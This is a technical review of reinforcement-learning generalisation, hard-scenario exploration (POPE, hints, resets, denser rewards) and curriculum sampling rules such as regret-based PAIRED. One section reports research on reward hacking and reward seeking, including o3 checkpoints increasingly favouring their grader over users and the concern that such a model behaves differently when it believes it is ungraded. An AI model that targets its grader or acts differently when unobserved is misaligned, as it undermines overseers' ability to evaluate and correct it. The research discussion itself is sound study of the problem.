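The kind of variety mattered more than how often the tracks changed. The researchers scored policies by success rate divided by lap time. Placing the gates at random instead of along a smooth curve cut this score by half. Replacing tracks once learning had levelled off raised the score by about 10%, while replacing them at random times lowered it by 3%. The study did not test moving gates, new kinds of obstacle or tracks built on different principles, so the 69.8% figure applies only to tracks broadly like those in training.

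### Skills that appear only after fine-tuning

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested transfer across far more varied scenarios. A Kinetix level is a two-dimensional physical scene made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls every motor and thruster and has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. Levels with this same goal can involve walking robots, cars, grasping or pinball. The researchers trained the agent for five billion steps on randomly generated levels, then tested it on levels they had designed by hand.

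To test whether the agent had learned to move unfamiliar bodies, Matthews and colleagues put the blue shape out of reach at the top of the scene and recorded whether the agent moved to the spot below it. It did so reliably with a car and a body driven by thrusters, and slightly less reliably with a snake. The tendency was weaker but still present with randomly generated bodies.

They then fine-tuned the agent on individual hard levels. Before fine-tuning, it could not solve the hard versions of two standard tests, a hopping robot and a walking robot. Afterwards it solved both competently, which agents trained from scratch on the same levels could not do consistently. An agent can therefore have skills that carry over to a new scenario even if its success rate there starts at zero. The agent also received small rewards for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together, which may have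 let it improve before its first success.

Another level, Car-Ramp, requires a car to back away from the goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Backing away reduces reward at first, and an agent trained from scratch for a billion steps never reached the goal. The general agent reached it in about 5% of attempts without any practice on the level, and did so reliably after a little fine-tuning. At a 5% success rate, a batch of 100 rollouts has a 99% chance of containing at least one success for fine-tuning to learn from.

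Only 2 of the 74 hand-made levels were ones that the general agent learned and training from scratch did not. Fine-tuning usually beat training from scratch, but it learned more slowly on Thruster-Large-Obstacles, perhaps because the agent first had to unlearn behaviour that had worked elsewhere. Before fine-tuning began, the general agent had already trained for five times as many steps as the failed Car-Ramp run. That is a lot of extra training for one level, but it becomes reasonable if the same agent is the starting point for dozens.

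### How many training tasks, and which ones

Korniak and colleagues measured how transfer changes as the number of training tasks grows. Their simulated robot arm had to pick up household objects in different rooms. The training sets ranged from a single task to 144, made up of 12 objects in 12 rooms each, and the original policy did about equally well on every set. They compared three ways of improving it:

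- **Imitating successes.** The policy trains on recordings of its own successful attempts.
- **Choosing among actions.** The policy stays fixed, and a critic picks the best of 32 actions that it proposes.
- **Training on the critic's ratings.** The policy itself changes so that it produces actions the critic rates highly.

After training on one task, the robot usually did worse than the original policy on new objects. With more training tasks, both methods that used a critic began to improve in new scenarios. The largest gains over the original policy were 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new rooms and 39 points for new objects. Imitating successes gave much smaller gains on new objects, with bowls the main exception.

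Training on 16 tasks together reduced the number of gradient steps needed by a factor of 2.9, which implies that part of what the critic learned on one task was useful on others. But this reduction applies to tasks in the training set and is not evidence of success on new ones.

Each task contributed 200 rollouts, so the set of 144 tasks also had 144 times as much data as a single task. Korniak and colleagues found that collecting more rollouts per task made little difference, which suggests the variety of tasks caused most of the improvement.

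Another experiment varied the objects and the rooms separately. Training on one object in more rooms helped the robot handle that object in new rooms, but even 16 rooms hardly improved its success with new objects. Training on more objects, each in a single room, raised success above the original policy's both in new rooms and with new objects. A new room mainly changes what the robot sees, while a new object often requires a different grasp.

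Success with new objects improved most when they resembled the training objects. Practice with spatulas helped with knives, and practice with boxes helped with bowls. When the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks, it gained bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers, and success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% under the method that chooses among actions. Under the method that retrained the policy on the critic's ratings, success with wine bottles rose only from 9% to 12% and stayed well below the original policy's level. The retraining method did better on average, but changing the policy's weights damaged its existing skill with wine bottles.

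Korniak and colleagues also ran experiments on LIBERO, a second benchmark whose tasks differ much more from one another, and found forgetting but no comparable gains on new tasks. All their experiments were in simulation.

The training method also affects which aspects of a skill carry over. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter robot policy to pick up objects and place them in containers in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*. Reinforcement learning transferred better than imitating demonstrations when the objects or instructions were new, and its advantage was larger when the starting positions changed or an object moved during the attempt. The two methods worked about equally well with new tables and textures. Reinforcement learning probably transferred better because demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, whereas a policy that learns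 by trial and error has to deal with its own mistakes.

### Combining skills in language models

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The question is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what their training text contained. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems.

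The models had 100 million parameters. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty of each problem, and the same calculation could appear as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final number were right.

In one experiment, models learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations during *pre-training*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then practised by reinforcement learning on problems from one of several difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, this practice raised the success rate on the first attempt but never the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. On longer problems, it raised that share by up to 42% when the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally. The improvement extended to problems with 15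 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the models had trained on.

Reinforcement learning can thus teach a model to combine operations it knows into longer solutions than it has seen, provided that the practice problems are just beyond its current ability. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the conflicting studies, because those that found no new ability mostly tested mathematics and coding, which pre-training already covers well. This could explain a lack of improvement in mathematics, but not why the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell, as Nguyen and colleagues found.

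Another experiment tested how much pre-training data from a new setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can transfer skills to it. In pre-training, one kind of story appeared with problems of every length up to 20 operations, while any stories of a second kind had only the simplest problems, with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, with problems of every length. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, and the share solved within 128 attempts rose by up to 60%.

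The most plausible explanation is that a model with almost no exposure never produced a correct answer in the new setting, so training had no correct answers to reinforce. The 1% figure comes from one experimental design with very small models, so it is not a general threshold, and the true boundary could be anywhere between 0.1% and 1%. It is also more data than it sounds, since 1% of the ten billion pre-training tokens is 100 million.

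The correct solutions suggest that the models did more than copy patterns from the familiar setting. On problems with up to 10 operations, solutions in the new setting mostly followed those patterns. On longer problems, the solutions more often had a new structure, especially when the models had seen enough of the new setting in pre-training.

If a model lacks a basic skill, it can learn that skill from supervised examples before reinforcement learning begins. Developers call this stage *mid-training* when the model continues to predict text, but from a narrower selection that is closer to the problems it will later practise on. Zhang and colleagues count one practice problem with six attempts as about the same amount of computation as 20,000 tokens of mid-training. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than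 reinforcement learning alone.

The best split of computation between examples and reinforcement learning depended on the length of the problems. Spending 20% on reinforcement learning gave the highest first-attempt success on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the range the models trained on. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, 80% worked better. Apparently, examples taught the basic steps with less computation, while reinforcement learning helped more with combining them into solutions longer than the examples.

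### Knowing the task and operating the interface

A language model that acts as an agent also has to operate its *harness*, the program that gives it instructions, carries out its actions and returns the results. One harness may expect terminal commands and another a structured list of function calls. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani et al., 2026) distinguishes *task competence*, knowing how to solve the problem, from *interface competence*, being able to carry out the solution through a particular harness. On a benchmark of medical-record tasks, the same untrained four-billion-parameter model's success rate ranged from about 4% to 36%, depending on which of three harnesses it used.

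They tested the distinction by training the two kinds of competence separately. For task competence, the model imitated a larger model's successful solutions, recorded through other harnesses. For interface competence, it practised using the target harness to carry out instructions that spelled out each operation. The table gives success rates through the target harness.

| Benchmark | Original model | Task examples only | Interface practice only | Both |
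|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls over several turns | 44.6% | 8.5% | 32.5% | 58.8% |
| Medical records | 3.7% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 34.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 18.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 37.0% |

In the function-calling benchmark, training on either examples from other harnesses or interface practice alone made the model worse, but training on both made it better. If the two effects had added up, the success rate would have fallen to zero. The examples from other harnesses taught the model something about the tasks but also disrupted its ability to use the target harness, which the interface practice restored. In the reasoning puzzles, the interface practice consisted only of copying out a given answer, so it cannot have taught the model how to solve them.

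Imitation through a single harness could greatly reduce success in other harnesses. Training on native function calls reduced success from 33.5% to 0.1% in a harness that used the JSON text format. Training through three harnesses avoided this collapse and usually matched or beat training through one.

Reinforcement learning caused much less of this damage. When the original model practised medical-record tasks through one harness, its success there rose from 36.1% to 59.8%, and it lost nothing on the other three. It stayed at 5.0% on the terminal harness, probably because it could barely operate the terminal and so couldn't apply what it had learned about the tasks. After earlier training had taught the model to use several harnesses, practice through one improved its success through some of the others. For instance, practice in the terminal raised success with native function calls from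 56.4% to 66.9%.

The comparison between the two training methods is imperfect because the imitation runs trained the model to predict every token in the recording, including the harness's messages, while reinforcement learning trained it only on the tokens it had written. This difference may explain some of the damage from imitation.

The interface exercises also suggest a simple test for a failing agent. Engineers can give it the full solution to carry out. If it still fails, more training on solving the problem is unlikely to help until it can use the interface.

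### When the strategy that carries over is an unwanted one

A policy can also learn something that works in every training scenario but is not what its designers intended. A possible example is *reward seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers did not intend.

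Reward hacking and reward seeking can each occur without the other. A well-known boat-racing program hacked its reward by going in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward to reason about. A coding model may consider writing code that only appears to pass the tests, conclude that a grader would probably notice, and solve the problem properly. This is reward seeking with a good result, but the result depends on the model believing that the grader would notice.

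Varied training may encourage reward seeking for the same reason that it encourages useful general skills. Suppose a training run has 10,000 rollouts, and each environment has a trick that works only there and takes 500 rollouts to learn. With 10 environments, each gets 1,000 rollouts, so the policy can learn all ten tricks. With 100 environments, each gets 100, which is too few to learn any. A strategy that works in every environment, whether it is reward seeking or a useful skill, still benefits from all 10,000.

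Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that making training more varied, while keeping total computation the same, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a simplified model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

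Training on varied scenarios discourages solutions tied to one scenario, but it does not select between wanted and unwanted strategies that work in all of them. Racetracks share gates, so flying through gates works in every training scenario, and a small flight controller cannot reason about its reward. A language model that trains on coding, mathematics and office work has a wider choice of strategies. One of the few things these tasks have in common is that something grades the result, so the model could also learn to target the grading.

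There is still little direct evidence. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, whose developers have released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

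The failed replication suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward seeking, but it does not refute the original result, because the two models and their training differ in many ways. Testing the prediction would require comparing equal amounts of narrow and varied training, but both experiments only compared less training with more.

Reward seeking would also be harder to correct than an ordinary shortcut. Engineers can move the reward to reveal that an agent has only learned to follow the floor of a maze, but this test would not reveal a model that works out what its grader will reward, because that model can adapt to any change in the reward. Better grading could make its behaviour acceptable during training, but engineers would still not know how it behaves when it believes nobody is grading it.

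## Getting a first success in a scenario that always fails

Skills learned elsewhere sometimes give a policy its first success in a new scenario, as they did for the Kinetix car that had to back up before a jump. When they don't, every rollout in the scenario's group fails, so all the advantages are zero and the scenario adds nothing to the update. Longer training then helps only if updates from other scenarios happen to change the policy in a way that lets it succeed.

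If a scenario has success rate p, a group of G rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight rollouts, this probability is 57% when p = 0.1 and 0.8%, or about one group in 125, when p = 0.001.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success | Rollouts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 100 |
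| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1,000 |

A larger group is more likely to include a success but uses more rollouts, so the policy still needs about 1,000 rollouts per success at the lowest success rate. Between successes, updates from other scenarios may undo what the policy learned from the last one.

A reward can also stay at zero because answers are cut off or graded incorrectly. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes one language-model run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model. In another run, on a simple arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3.

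### Why more exploration was not enough

The most thorough study of this problem is *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, January 2026). It used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with four billion parameters, which solved fewer than half of the problems in a widely used mathematics set within 32 attempts at each.

Qu and colleagues counted a problem as hard if the model failed all of 128 attempts, each up to about 32,000 tokens long. A problem can meet this definition without having a success rate of zero. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it still has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts. The original model solved 0.57% of the hard problems on the first attempt when they evaluated it. Some of these problems were therefore solvable, though very difficult, and ordinary reinforcement learning could make progress on them.

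They first tried to make the model explore more by adding an *entropy bonus*, which rewards it for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. The outputs became increasingly random, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training.

Looser clipping had much the same result. Qu and colleagues raised the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability, so that rare successes would affect training more. They argue that a single step cannot move enough probability onto a rare solution. Each step mainly makes the model less confident in its usual tokens, and over many steps its outputs become more random.

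Training on pass@k made results worse as k grew. If the model never succeeds in one attempt, it never succeeds in k attempts either, so pass@k provides no gradient. When an attempt does succeed, pass@k also rewards wrong answers in the same group, because they belong to sets of k answers that contain a correct one. At the extreme, with k = 8 and eight rollouts, one success earns all eight the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones.

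Qu and colleagues tested whether easier problems could teach the missing skills by mixing 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. Performance on the hard problems improved faster at first than with hard problems alone, but levelled off lower. Adding problems with a 60% success rate instead helped even less. Qu and colleagues attribute the plateau to ray interference, the winner-take-all learning that Schaul and colleagues described.

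A smaller experiment trained a model on one hard problem, either alone or with one easy problem. On the hard problem alone, the model usually earned no reward until it succeeded by luck, and then learned quickly. Adding an easy problem with very different wording slowed this learning considerably. Adding one with very similar wording sped it up slightly, according to the paper's text, but a figure caption describes it as slower than training on the hard problem alone. The two easy problems had similar success rates at the start, so difficulty doesn't explain their different effects.

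### Starting from part of a solution

The method that worked gives the model the beginning of a written solution:

1. Cut the solution at evenly spaced points and let the original model continue from each one.
2. Keep the shortest beginning from which the model reaches the correct answer at least once. If none works, use a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Make a guided version of the problem, which contains this beginning and an instruction to study it and carry on from there.
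4. Train on guided and unguided versions in equal numbers, with ordinary on-policy reinforcement learning.

Suppose giving the model the beginning of a written solution raises its success rate from 0.001 to 0.1. The share of groups of eight attempts that contain a success then rises from 0.8% to 57%. Training reinforces only what the model writes after that beginning, so the model is never trained to reproduce the written solution.

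The finished model has to solve the problem without guidance, so what it learns from guided attempts has to carry over to unguided ones. Qu and colleagues explain that guided practice teaches the model to finish the problem from a promising intermediate point, so an unguided attempt only has to reach some such point. Reasoning models also tend to restate what they have read, check it and go back to earlier steps, so guided attempts pass through lines of thought that an unguided attempt could plausibly reach.

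To test this explanation, they told the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of the given text. The model did better on the guided versions but worse on the unguided ones. This is good evidence that restating the given text helps the skill carry over to the unguided versions, although the changed instruction may have altered the model's reasoning in other ways.

The table gives success rates after training on different mixtures. The hard problems are the ones in the training set. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions from 2025, used only for testing.

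| Training problems | Hard, first attempt | Hard, within 16 | AIME, first attempt | HMMT, first attempt | HMMT, within 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| 256 hard, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy, with guidance | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% | 67.2% |
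| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy, with guidance | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% | 70.4% |

Guidance helped most in the mixture with 1,000 easy problems, where it raised first-attempt success on hard problems from 2.2% to 14.0%. Interference may not explain all of the drop to 2.2%, because hard problems made up only a fifth of that mixture and the model may have trained on them less.

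The competition results are weaker evidence. In the largest mixture, guidance made almost no difference on AIME. On HMMT, which is harder, it added 3.4 points on the first attempt and 10.3 within 16 attempts. Each competition has only about 30 problems, so these gains are roughly one and three extra problems.

An earlier version of the study, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, warns that if the model is given so much of the solution that the problem becomes too easy, the skill it learns does not carry over to solving the problem without guidance. For example, if the given text contains the decisive idea and leaves only arithmetic, the model practises arithmetic instead of learning to find the idea.

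### The cost of a solution

*POPE* works only if someone already has a solution. Mathematics training sets often include solutions, but a list of failures from a robot or a game usually doesn't.

A stronger model can sometimes provide a useful hint. In *Beacon* (2026), a method for models that reason about images with the help of code, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tries to solve each problem on which every attempt failed. If its solution is correct, it writes a hint that leaves out the answer. This method relies on the stronger model to find a solution, so it fails wherever that model fails too. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints aimed at a specific failed attempt, but that model still requires a reference solution as input.

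Other methods differ mainly in when they give help. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) starts with unguided attempts and reveals the first part of the solution only for problems where they all fail. It keeps a guided answer only if it earns a higher reward than every unguided one, since a hint can mislead. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a large model from Baidu, describes partial hints that developers gradually shortened as the model improved. Qu and colleagues found no need for such a schedule and kept the same beginning of the solution throughout.

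Developers also have to decide whether to keep the hint in the prompt during the update. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps it, so training stays on-policy, but the model may come to depend on the hint. *Beacon* replaces the hinted prompt with the original one, which directly trains the model to answer without the hint. The update then reinforces an answer that the model would rarely have given to the original prompt, which can make training less stable.

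### Demonstrations and starting states

Qu and colleagues got poor results from training the model to imitate the same solutions, which looks simpler because supervised learning doesn't have to wait for a success. After imitating full written solutions, the model solved 2.0% of the hard problems on the first attempt, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%.

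Written solutions are short and leave out the false starts and checks that the model normally relies on. Training on them for several passes led the model to memorise the text, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either style. Qu and colleagues also tried demonstrations closer to the model's own style, joining the beginning of a written solution to a successful continuation from the model. This raised success on the hard set only to 5.1%. The imitation had made the outputs less varied, and reinforcement learning from that starting point still solved fewer problems than guidance did.

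Imitation has worked much better in robotics, where the demonstrations often come from policies with the same body and actions as the learner. For example, one network learned all 50 Meta-World tasks this way. But even in robotics, demonstrations from an expert with access to hidden information omit the exploratory actions a generalist may need.

An engineer can also get first successes with a *reset*, which starts the rollout close to the goal. In a maze with ten junctions, each with one right and one wrong turn, a policy that turns at random gets through with probability 1/1,024. If it starts with three junctions left, it succeeds one time in eight, so a group of eight rollouts has a 66% chance of containing a success. Once the policy has mastered those three junctions, the engineer moves the start back by one junction, and the policy succeeds half the time.

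Resets require a simulator that can restore a chosen state, and a way to find useful states. A recorded solution supplies such states. The Go-Explore family of methods, which *POPE* cites as related, instead returns to promising states that the agent found earlier. For a language model, the beginning of a written solution serves a similar purpose to a restored state.

Resets fail if the policy can't reach the chosen states by itself. A robot that always starts with a plug held at the right angle may learn to insert it without learning the grasp that produces that angle. The starting state therefore has to move all the way back to the real beginning before the scenario counts as solved. On a physical robot, a person may also have to restore the scene by hand before each attempt.

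### Easier variants of the same scenario

Easy problems did little for Qu and colleagues, but Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that they can help a model learn a task it always fails. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, it never succeeded, even after training on these graphs alone. When half the training graphs instead had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the larger ones with the same algorithm. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the larger ones.

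Training on other easy graphs did not help the model solve the hard task. On graphs with two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer. On graphs with five branches of two nodes, it could look up the answer directly, so it never learned to go back from a dead end. In both cases the average training reward leveled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half.

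Mixing all four kinds of graph in equal parts also worked, so an engineer with several variants doesn't have to guess in advance which one teaches the right behaviour.

The two studies are compatible. The same procedure works on all the graphs, which is to follow a branch to its end, go back and try the next, whereas two competition problems may have little in common beyond the subject. An easier variant is useful if solving it requires the behaviour missing in the hard scenario, but not if a shortcut works. Robot and game simulators can often generate useful variants, for example with a lower obstacle or a shorter route. For a collection of unrelated problems, there may be no known way to make them.

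One way to make a variant of a mathematics problem is to reverse it, which requires only the answer, not a worked solution. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reverses problems that a model failed in all eight attempts. For example, if the original problem is to find how far a car travels in two hours at 60 km/h, the reversed problem is to find the speed from the distance and the time. Training on the reversed problems gave an average score of 36.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 30.9% for training on the original hard problems. This was about the same as ordinary training on the full set, which gave 36.7%.

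### Denser rewards

A reward for partial progress can distinguish between rollouts that all fail. If the best of eight rollouts scores 0.4 for getting close and the other seven score 0, the best has an advantage of +0.35 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.05. Verma recommends graded rewards for this reason.

The difficulty is measuring progress. Some methods for language models score each reasoning step by how much it changes the success rate, which they estimate with extra rollouts. Prakash and Buvanesh tested one of these, VinePPO, on the ten-by-ten graphs. All the extra rollouts failed too, so every step scored 0 − 0 = 0, and the dense reward contained no more information than the final result.

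Prakash and Buvanesh then let stronger models, which could solve most of the large graphs, continue from each step. Now 50% to 60% of the steps received a non-zero score, but the trained model still never succeeded, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the stronger models solved the task too differently from the model in training for it to benefit from the steps they found useful.

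A denser reward is easier to obtain when a simulator can measure progress directly, such as by the distance between two objects. It can still mislead the agent, as it did when the Kinetix car had to back up. *Reward-Zero* (2026), which scores progress by comparing the agent's experience with a written description of the task, notes that poorly designed rewards can slow learning or encourage unintended strategies. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A denser reward should therefore always come with a separate count of real successes.

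### When hard scenarios do harm

A first success doesn't guarantee that learning will follow. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three models of up to three billion parameters on mathematics. Some problems started with a success rate below 10% but were solved at least once during training. About half of these were still below 10% when test performance stopped improving.

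Chen and colleagues made sure that one answer in every group of eight was correct, reusing earlier successes where necessary, but the model still did not improve on the stubborn problems. Neither loosening the clipping nor removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its original version made a difference. They also had GPT-5 write similar problems and break the originals into smaller parts. The model being trained learned the parts well but still failed to combine them.

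Many of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a three-dimensional region. It described the region as a square, multiplied the square's area by an unjustified factor of 1/8, and got the correct answer, 32. Reinforcing that answer teaches the model nothing it can use on other problems. Chen and colleagues also found that the gradients of these problems had little in common with those of other problems, even ones that GPT-5 had written to need the same strategy.

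Accidental successes can damage the model as well as waste effort. In a group of eight answers, GRPO gives a single correct answer an advantage of about 2.6, but each of four correct answers gets only 1. It therefore reinforces a lucky guess on a hard problem unusually strongly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained a model on one problem per run. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved its test scores. Some hard problems improved them too, but many lowered them sharply, sometimes below the original model's. On one geometry problem, training rewarded the answer "40" with no reasoning. Training on easy and medium problems together also gave better results than training on the full set, which included the hardest problems.

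*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. After 512 steps on hard problems only, a three-billion-parameter model solved 69.9% of one olympiad benchmark within 128 attempts per problem, compared with 68.8% for the original model and 66.4% for a version trained on easy problems. By 2,048 steps, the model trained on hard problems no longer solved some easier ones and its overall score had fallen, but it kept improving on problems the original could never solve.

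This experiment left out every problem still unsolved after an initial training run, which may explain why hard problems did less harm than in the other studies. The forgetting is also a reason to keep easier problems in the mixture. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, easier problems interfered with learning on the hard ones, but guidance prevented most of that interference.

### When to set a scenario aside

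Verma recommends choosing a stopping rule before the run starts. If the first steps produce no reward and no group with mixed results, the engineer stops the run and changes the task. The rule needs to count results over many steps. Verma nearly cancelled a run on hard competition mathematics because 70% of its steps had zero reward, but the model was learning steadily from the rest.

The number of failed attempts can be used to estimate how many more a first success may take. If all n attempts fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 128 attempts that limit is 2.3%, so the first success could take another 50 rollouts or another 50,000. After 3,000 failures the limit is 0.1%, so a success will probably take at least 1,000 more. With 200 such scenarios, one success in each would take at least 200,000 rollouts, and those rollouts might be more useful elsewhere.

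It makes sense to set a scenario aside if it has used up its budget and there is no solution, useful reset, suitable easier variant or trustworthy measure of progress. It also makes sense if the policy's occasional successes turn out to be lucky guesses, or if the success rate stays low after the other scenarios have levelled off. For lucky guesses, a stricter grader may help more than further training.

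The decision to set a scenario aside holds only for the current policy. A later version may have learned a skill that makes the first success likely, so engineers should retry these scenarios regularly. Eight attempts per retry are too few, since a policy that now succeeds 5% of the time would usually still fail all eight.

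## Choosing which scenarios to train on

After engineers set aside the hopeless scenarios, the training program still needs a rule for how often each remaining scenario appears. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that the current mixture of scenarios determines what the policy learns, and the policy's results then determine the next mixture.

Suppose a policy can train on 100 scenarios. It succeeds 95% of the time in 80 of them, half the time in 15 and never in the other 5. The table gives each group's share of the training rollouts under different rules. The two regret rows assume that a perfect policy would always succeed in a solvable scenario.

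| Rule | Weight of a scenario with success rate p | 80 mostly solved | 15 half solved | 5 never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Replaying failures | 1 − p | 24% | 45% | 30% |
| Worst-case adversary | everything on the lowest return | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Highest regret, the five are solvable | everything on the highest regret | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Highest regret, the five are impossible | everything on the highest regret | 0% | 100% | 0% |
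| Learnability | p(1 − p) | 50% | 50% | 0% |

For failure replay, the group weights are 80 × 0.05 = 4, 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 and 5 × 1 = 5, for a total of 16.5. For learnability, they are 3.8, 3.75 and 0.

### Uniform sampling

The oldest rule is to sample every scenario with equal probability. When a simulator generates the scenarios by drawing their parameters at random, researchers call this *domain randomisation*. This rule trains the policy to maximise its average return over all scenarios, so even a perfectly trained policy may still do badly in a particular one.

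Random generation typically fails because it seldom produces the scenarios that matter. Dennis and colleagues trained agents in grids with randomly placed walls, then tested them in two human-designed mazes, Labyrinth and Maze, where they failed every trial. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) drew instructions and grid worlds independently, so an agent might be told to open a red door in a world without doors. Most combinations were impossible, and agents trained on uniform samples solved almost nothing. Agents trained with the regret-based replay methods described below did far better.

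When random scenarios are varied and mostly solvable, uniform sampling (domain randomisation) is hard to beat. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading regret-based methods did no better than it when four simulated robots had to navigate without colliding.

### Replaying failures, and forgetting

A natural way to use a list of failures is to sample each scenario in proportion to its failure rate. If a perfect policy would always succeed, the failure rate equals the regret, and this rule can work very well. Rutherford and colleagues tested it on a single simulated robot that steers by laser range readings. Ranking maps by failure rate, and using only maps known to be solvable, matched the best method in the study. Without the solvability check, the method did poorly because it ranked impossible maps highly.

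In the example, failure replay spends 30% of training on five scenarios that may teach the policy nothing, and this share grows as the policy improves. The share rises to 51% once the policy solves the 15 half-solved scenarios 95% of the time, and to 84% once it solves all 95 scenarios outside these five 99% of the time.

Training only on failures can also make the policy forget scenarios it has mastered, because they drop out of the mixture while updates from the others keep changing the shared parameters. This may be partly why Song and Schneider's walker got worse when it trained only on random courses it currently failed. Weighting scenarios by failure rate is safer than dropping the mastered ones. If the success rate in a mastered scenario falls from 95% to 80%, its weight quadruples.

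Learnability sampling also corrects small losses, since the same fall in success rate raises the weight from 0.0475 to 0.16. But if the policy forgets a scenario completely, its success rate p and its weight both drop to zero, and the scenario is never sampled again. Both rules also depend on recent measurements, because a success rate recorded before the policy forgot a scenario does not reflect the loss.

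### Worst-case adversaries

A worst-case adversary is a program that picks the scenarios in which the policy earns the lowest return. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, no other policy has a higher worst-case return. But this guarantee is useless if even one scenario is impossible, such as a maze with no way out.

Dennis and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated hopping robot. The adversary applied forces to the robot's joints, and the limit on these forces rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's strength over 300 training iterations. At full strength, the adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. An adversary rewarded for regret kept the task feasible. In the human-designed mazes, agents trained against a worst-case adversary solved 10% of trials in Labyrinth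 and none in Maze.

### Regret-based environment design

Dennis and colleagues proposed regret as the adversary's goal in a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). It trains three networks together:

1. A generator builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the walls, one at a time.
2. The protagonist, which is the policy the engineers want, attempts the maze several times. So does a second policy, the antagonist.
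3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

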